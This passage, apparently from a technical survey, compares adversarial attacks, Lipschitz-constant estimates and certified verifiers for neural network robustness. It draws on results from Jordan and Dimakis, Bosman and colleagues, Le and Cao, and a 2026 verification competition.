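The running example and the sum of 784 inputs both have a known local variation V. Both use a max-norm ball around the origin, with radius 1 for the running example and 0.1 for the sum.

| Method | Running example | Sum of 784 inputs | Type of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 random points (expected value) | 200/201 ≈ 0.995 | about 4.4 | Lower bound on V |
| One-step gradient attack | 1 | 78.4 | Lower bound on V |
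| Exact calculation | 1 | 78.4 | V |
| Alpha-CROWN | 2 | 78.4 | Upper bound on V |
| Interval propagation | 5 | 78.4 | Upper bound on V |

A method's accuracy on one network does not reliably predict its accuracy on another. On the running example, sampling is almost perfect, while the upper bounds are too high by factors of two and five. On the sum, the upper bounds are exact because the function has no ReLUs and uses each input only once, but 100 random points reach only about 6% of V.

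### Errors in estimates of L

Jordan and Dimakis used LipMIP to compute the exact L for two groups of small networks, then measured the average error of seven other methods. All the figures are for perturbations in the max norm.

The first group was 20 of the small classifiers described earlier, which have 784 inputs and distinguish handwritten ones from sevens. Jordan and Dimakis trained each for ten epochs (passes through the training data) and tested it on 20 randomly centred balls of radius 0.1.

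The second group consisted of 20 networks with ten inputs, trained for 500 epochs on 2,000 random points in the unit cube. Twenty of these points each received a random class, and the rest took the class of the nearest of the twenty. The three hidden layers had 20, 30 and either 20 or 30 neurons (the paper gives both figures for the third). The region was the whole cube, which is a max-norm ball of radius 0.5 around its centre.

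| Method | Type | Error, MNIST | Time, MNIST | Error, synthetic | Time, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random gradients | Lower bound | −41.96% | 0.334 s | −32.68% | 0.297 s |
| CLEVER | Heuristic | −36.97% | 20.574 s | +28.45% | 1.849 s |
| LipMIP | Exact | 0% | 69.187 s | 0% | 38.844 s |
| LipLP | Upper bound | +39.39% | 0.226 s | +362.43% | 0.030 s |
| Fast-Lip | Upper bound | +63.41% | 0.002 s | +388.14% | 0.001 s |
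| LipSDP | Upper bound | +113.92% | 20.570 s | +39.07% | 2.704 s |
| SeqLip | Heuristic | +119.53% | 0.022 s | +98.98% | 0.016 s |
| Product of layer norms | Upper bound | +212.68% | under 0.001 s | +996.96% | under 0.001 s |

SeqLip, which Virmaux and Scaman proposed, searches greedily for the combination of active neurons that stretches the input most.

These errors carry over to the certified radius, which is the margin divided by L. An estimate of L that is 42% too low gives a radius about 1.7 times the one the exact L would give, so it may not be safe. Fast-Lip's radii are safe, but its average overestimate of L shrinks them to roughly 61% of the exact-L value on the MNIST networks and 20% on the synthetic ones.

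Fast-Lip beats LipSDP on the MNIST networks but is far worse on the synthetic ones, probably for two reasons. First, LipSDP produces a Euclidean bound, which Jordan and Dimakis multiplied by the square root of the number of inputs, a factor of 28 for MNIST but only 3.2 for the synthetic networks. Second, Fast-Lip's bound depends on the size of the ball, while LipSDP's is global. A ball that fills the whole cube is likely to leave many more neurons unstable than a ball of radius 0.1.

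Converting between norms can badly distort a comparison. In another experiment on MNIST networks, with perturbations in the 1-norm, LipSDP's average error was +16,147%. Here L is the largest single entry of the gradient, which never exceeds the gradient's Euclidean length, so LipSDP's bound on that length needs no conversion. Without the factor of 28, which Jordan and Dimakis describe applying in this case too, the error would be about +480%.

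CLEVER's error changes sign between the two groups, probably because they differ in the number of inputs. With 784 inputs, the samples probably miss the steepest regions, since the error fell only from 42% with 1,000 gradients to 37% with CLEVER's 512,000. With ten inputs, the samples probably come much closer to the true maximum. But the batch maxima still vary, so the fitted curve extends beyond the largest of them, and its endpoint can lie above L.

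The results for 1-norm perturbations fit this explanation. CLEVER's average error was −38% on the MNIST networks and −13% on untrained networks with 16 inputs. On synthetic networks with ten inputs it was apparently +4%. (The paper's table gives this error to LipMIP and an error of zero to CLEVER, but the running times suggest that the two rows are swapped.)

The comparison does not include PGD or alpha-CROWN, which estimate changes in the output rather than slopes. It also predates tighter upper bounds on L, such as those of Shi and colleagues. Jordan and Dimakis (2021), in *Provable Lipschitz Certification for Generative Models*, enclose the possible gradients in a zonotope, which is a box that a linear map has stretched and tilted. Unlike an upright box, a zonotope can represent the dependence of two gradient entries on the same neuron. In the running example, the zonotope is exactly the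 diamond of possible gradients, whose largest 1-norm is 1, whereas separate intervals give 2. Maximising a norm over a zonotope is difficult in general, so the method computes an upper bound on the maximum instead. Jordan and Dimakis report tighter bounds than earlier methods on small test networks.

### Attacks and proofs on the same images

Attacks and output bounds both address whether the predicted class can change, so together they can give an upper and a lower limit on a network's robust accuracy. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, the limits from PGD and CROWN were 75.5 percentage points apart on the digit classifier CNN-A. Beta-CROWN reduced this gap by 69.5 points, so CROWN's loose bounds accounted for at least that much of it.

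Distances give more detail than accuracy at one radius. Salman and colleagues found that PGD's distances were up to five times the certified radii. On small networks, a complete verifier can close most of this gap. *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* (Bosman, Berger and colleagues, 2025) showed this with 12 fully connected digit classifiers. The study used the first 100 training and first 100 test images, excluding those that a network misclassified. For each remaining image, it searched a grid from 0.001 to 0.399 in steps of 0.002 for the largest max-norm radius that the verifier could prove safe.

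The search is a variant of binary search that checks two radii at a time. If the verifier proves the larger radius safe, the smaller one must be safe too, so its check can stop. If the smaller radius has a counterexample, so does the larger one. On the training images, the search averaged about 12 checks and 3.5 hours of processor time per image, with a one-hour limit per check. In at most 61 of the study's 2,301 combinations of network and image, timeouts or memory errors left more than one grid step between the proved radius and the smallest radius with a counterexample.

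Which of two networks is more robust can depend on the radius at which they are compared, even when the computed robustness radii are nearly exact. At a radius of 0.012, one network had a robust accuracy of 100% on the training images and another had 93%. At 0.04, the first network's robust accuracy was 49% and the second's was 66%.

An image that is hard to attack on one network may be easy to attack on another. Bosman and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the images have the same order of safe radius on both networks and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Across pairs of networks, the correlation averaged 0.55 on the training images and 0.39 on the test images, and the lowest value was 0.13. If networks are compared on different images, the results could therefore reflect the choice of images as much as the networks.

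For 11 of the 12 networks, the safe radii were compatible with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the radii follow a bell curve. The radii did not differ significantly between training and test images. Bosman and colleagues suggest that such a distribution could reduce the need for computationally intensive checks on new images. However, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test they used is weak at this sample size. With 100 images, it rejects a proposed distribution only if the observed and proposed shares of images below some radius differ by at least about 14 percentage points. For two samples of 100 images, the difference must be at least about 19 points. The test could therefore miss a poor fit among the smallest radii, which matter most for safety but occur in few images.

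### Variation between training seeds

Certified results can also vary between networks trained by the same procedure. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten copies of a small MNIST classifier that differed only in the random seed, which controls the random choices made during training. They stopped training each copy once it reached 99.4% test accuracy, and the standard deviation of the accuracies was only 0.057 percentage points. Le and Cao then ran α,β-CROWN for up to five minutes per image to try to prove robustness for 100 test images.

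| Max-norm radius | Average share of images proved robust | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points |
| 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points |
| 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points |

The spread looks less extreme when expressed as a difference in radius. The average share falls by about 30 points for each 0.001 increase in the radius, so a difference of roughly 0.001, or about 15%, between the copies' typical certified radii would be enough to produce the observed spread. The figures also don't distinguish timeouts from counterexamples, so without attack results they cannot show whether the copies differ in robustness or in how difficult they are to verify.

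Le and Cao repeated the experiment with images of the surface of Mars, which the networks classified by whether they showed frost. The standard deviation across the ten networks was between 4.9 and 6.3 points at five of the six radii, and 11.8 points at the largest. If the networks were equally robust overall and differed only by chance on individual images, a sample of 100 images would still give a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. The networks may therefore differ little in overall robustness at most radii.

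Comparing the first 50 images with the other 50 supports this reading. On MNIST, the networks with the most proofs on one half also had the most on the other, with a correlation of at least 96.6%. On the Mars images, the correlation was between 31.1% and 83.4%, depending on the radius. Ten networks are too few to measure the Mars correlation precisely. At 31%, its 95% confidence interval is from about −40% to 79%.

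Le and Cao also list 11 papers that reported improvements in certified robustness of 2 to 10 percentage points without confidence intervals, and they consider such improvements unconvincing. The missing intervals are a real weakness, but the ten copies are only indirect evidence about those papers' results. The papers propose ways to increase certified robustness, while the ten copies had ordinary training and were tested at radii where the proved share changes quickly. Networks with certified training may vary less. The variation matters for claims that one training method is better than another, but it doesn't invalidate any individual proof, because a proof concerns one particular network.

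### Proved, refuted and undecided cases in the 2026 competition

In the competition's regular track, α,β-CROWN proved 1,982 properties and refuted 1,182, according to Ladner and colleagues. Vibecheck came second, proving 1,947 and refuting 1,161. Excluding two sets of very small networks, the track contained 3,175 cases, of which α,β-CROWN left 208 undecided and answered one incorrectly. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on selected sets.

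| Set of cases | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Traffic signs, binary networks | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Networks with certified training | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Vision transformers | 123 | 0 | 77 |

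Fewer than 7% of all cases remained undecided, but this figure depends heavily on how the organisers and contributors chose the cases. About a third of the cases involve sentence classifiers with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, and all of these were decided. The set of networks with certified training deliberately includes hard cases. Before the competition, α,β-CROWN had failed to decide 18 of the set's 60 cases within 1,000 seconds.

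### Whether the methods rank networks alike

Different methods can rank two networks in opposite orders, even on the same ball. For example, on the square of radius 1, the linear network 1.5·x1 has V = 1.5 and the running example has V = 1. Alpha-CROWN gives the exact value of 1.5 for the linear network but 2 for the running example, so it ranks the running example as less stable when it is actually more stable.

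Sampling can also rank two networks in the wrong order. Suppose one network outputs the sum of its 784 inputs and the other outputs 100 times the largest absolute input. On the max-norm ball of radius 0.1, a million random points give estimates of V of about 8 for the first network and almost 10 for the second, while the true values are 78.4 and 10. The order of two networks is certain only if the proved lower bound for one exceeds the proved upper bound for the other.

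Even the strongest verifiers may not meet this condition. Ladner and colleagues include results for six convolutional networks with certified training, three standard networks and a wider version of each. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images per network. Each network's true robust accuracy lies between the share of images it proved robust and that share plus the share it left undecided.

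| Dataset and radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Proved robust | Undecided | Range for robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04–72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28–74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 35.49–36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 34.60–35.92% |
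| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 27.81–30.17% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 28.35–32.36% |

The ranges overlap in all three pairs, so the results do not establish which network is more robust. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the standard network leads by almost six points in proved accuracy, but the wide network's true robust accuracy could be up to 8.6 points higher.

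Estimates of L can also exaggerate the differences between networks. When Jordan and Dimakis trained increasingly wide networks with two inputs, the exact L increased only slightly, while the absolute errors of the faster methods kept growing. Someone using only those methods would conclude that width makes networks steeper by an amount that is mostly estimation error.

### How training changes the gap

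Training tends to make L larger and harder to estimate. Jordan and Dimakis trained a network with two inputs for 1,000 epochs and computed the exact L every 25 epochs. Both L and the absolute errors of the other methods increased during training. Of the training methods they compared, adversarial training with the fast gradient sign method kept L lowest. A penalty on the squared weights, a common way to prevent overfitting, led to a larger L than no penalty.

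Bosman and colleagues found that adversarial training increased the safe radii in most cases but generally also increased the computation needed for verification. For some networks trained on CIFAR-10 or photographs of traffic signs, measuring the radii precisely by complete verification required too much computation.

Certified training narrows the gap more directly. In Salman and colleagues' experiments at radius 0.1, the gap between PGD and the best linear program was 46 percentage points after adversarial training and 4 after certified training.

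However, the six networks in the competition report show that certified training can still leave a large share of inputs undecided. At a radius of 2/255, widening the CIFAR-10 network more than doubled the undecided share, from 6.6% to 14.3%. At 8/255, the share stayed at 1.3% when the network was widened. Training for the larger radius probably puts more weight on tight bounds but lowers ordinary accuracy, which was about 57%, compared with 84–85% at the smaller radius.

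### How to read a wide gap

A weak attack, a loose bound or a combination of both can cause a wide gap, and the two numbers alone do not reveal which. Consider twice the function q from the section on attacks, on the interval from −1 to 1:

2q(x) = 6·ReLU(x − 0.5) − x

For 2q(x), PGD from the centre finds an output change of 1 at the left end of the interval, and CROWN proves that V is at most 2. The attack missed the maximum, because 2q(x) reaches 2 at the right end. The two methods give the same values for the running example, but V is 1 there, so CROWN's bound is loose.

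To build the competition's set of vision transformer cases, the contributors kept only images for which PGD found no adversarial example in 1,000 restarts of 100 steps and a simple method similar to CROWN found no proof. Neither method had therefore settled any of the 200 cases. α,β-CROWN then proved 123 of them, so the simple method's bounds had been too loose for those. No tool found a counterexample in the other 77. The verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200, but it gave ten incorrect answers on other sets. This set would rarely expose a false proof, because the PGD filter had removed most cases with counterexamples.

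The 2026 version of SoundnessBench, by contrast, contains hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples in 45 of 60 cases, while PyRAT, the third-placed verifier, found them in only seven. Taking a failed PGD attack as a sign of robustness would be a serious mistake on these networks.

More computation can help explain the gap between the two limits. The first attack was weak if a different attack or more restarts find many new adversarial examples, and the first bound was loose if splitting more cases produces many new proofs. A complete verifier can also check a random subset of the images and show how often the attack missed an adversarial example and how often the bound failed to prove a robust image, as long as it finishes on most of them. Its results may not apply to the images on which it times out, since those may be unusual. If neither limit moves, the true value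 can still lie anywhere between them.
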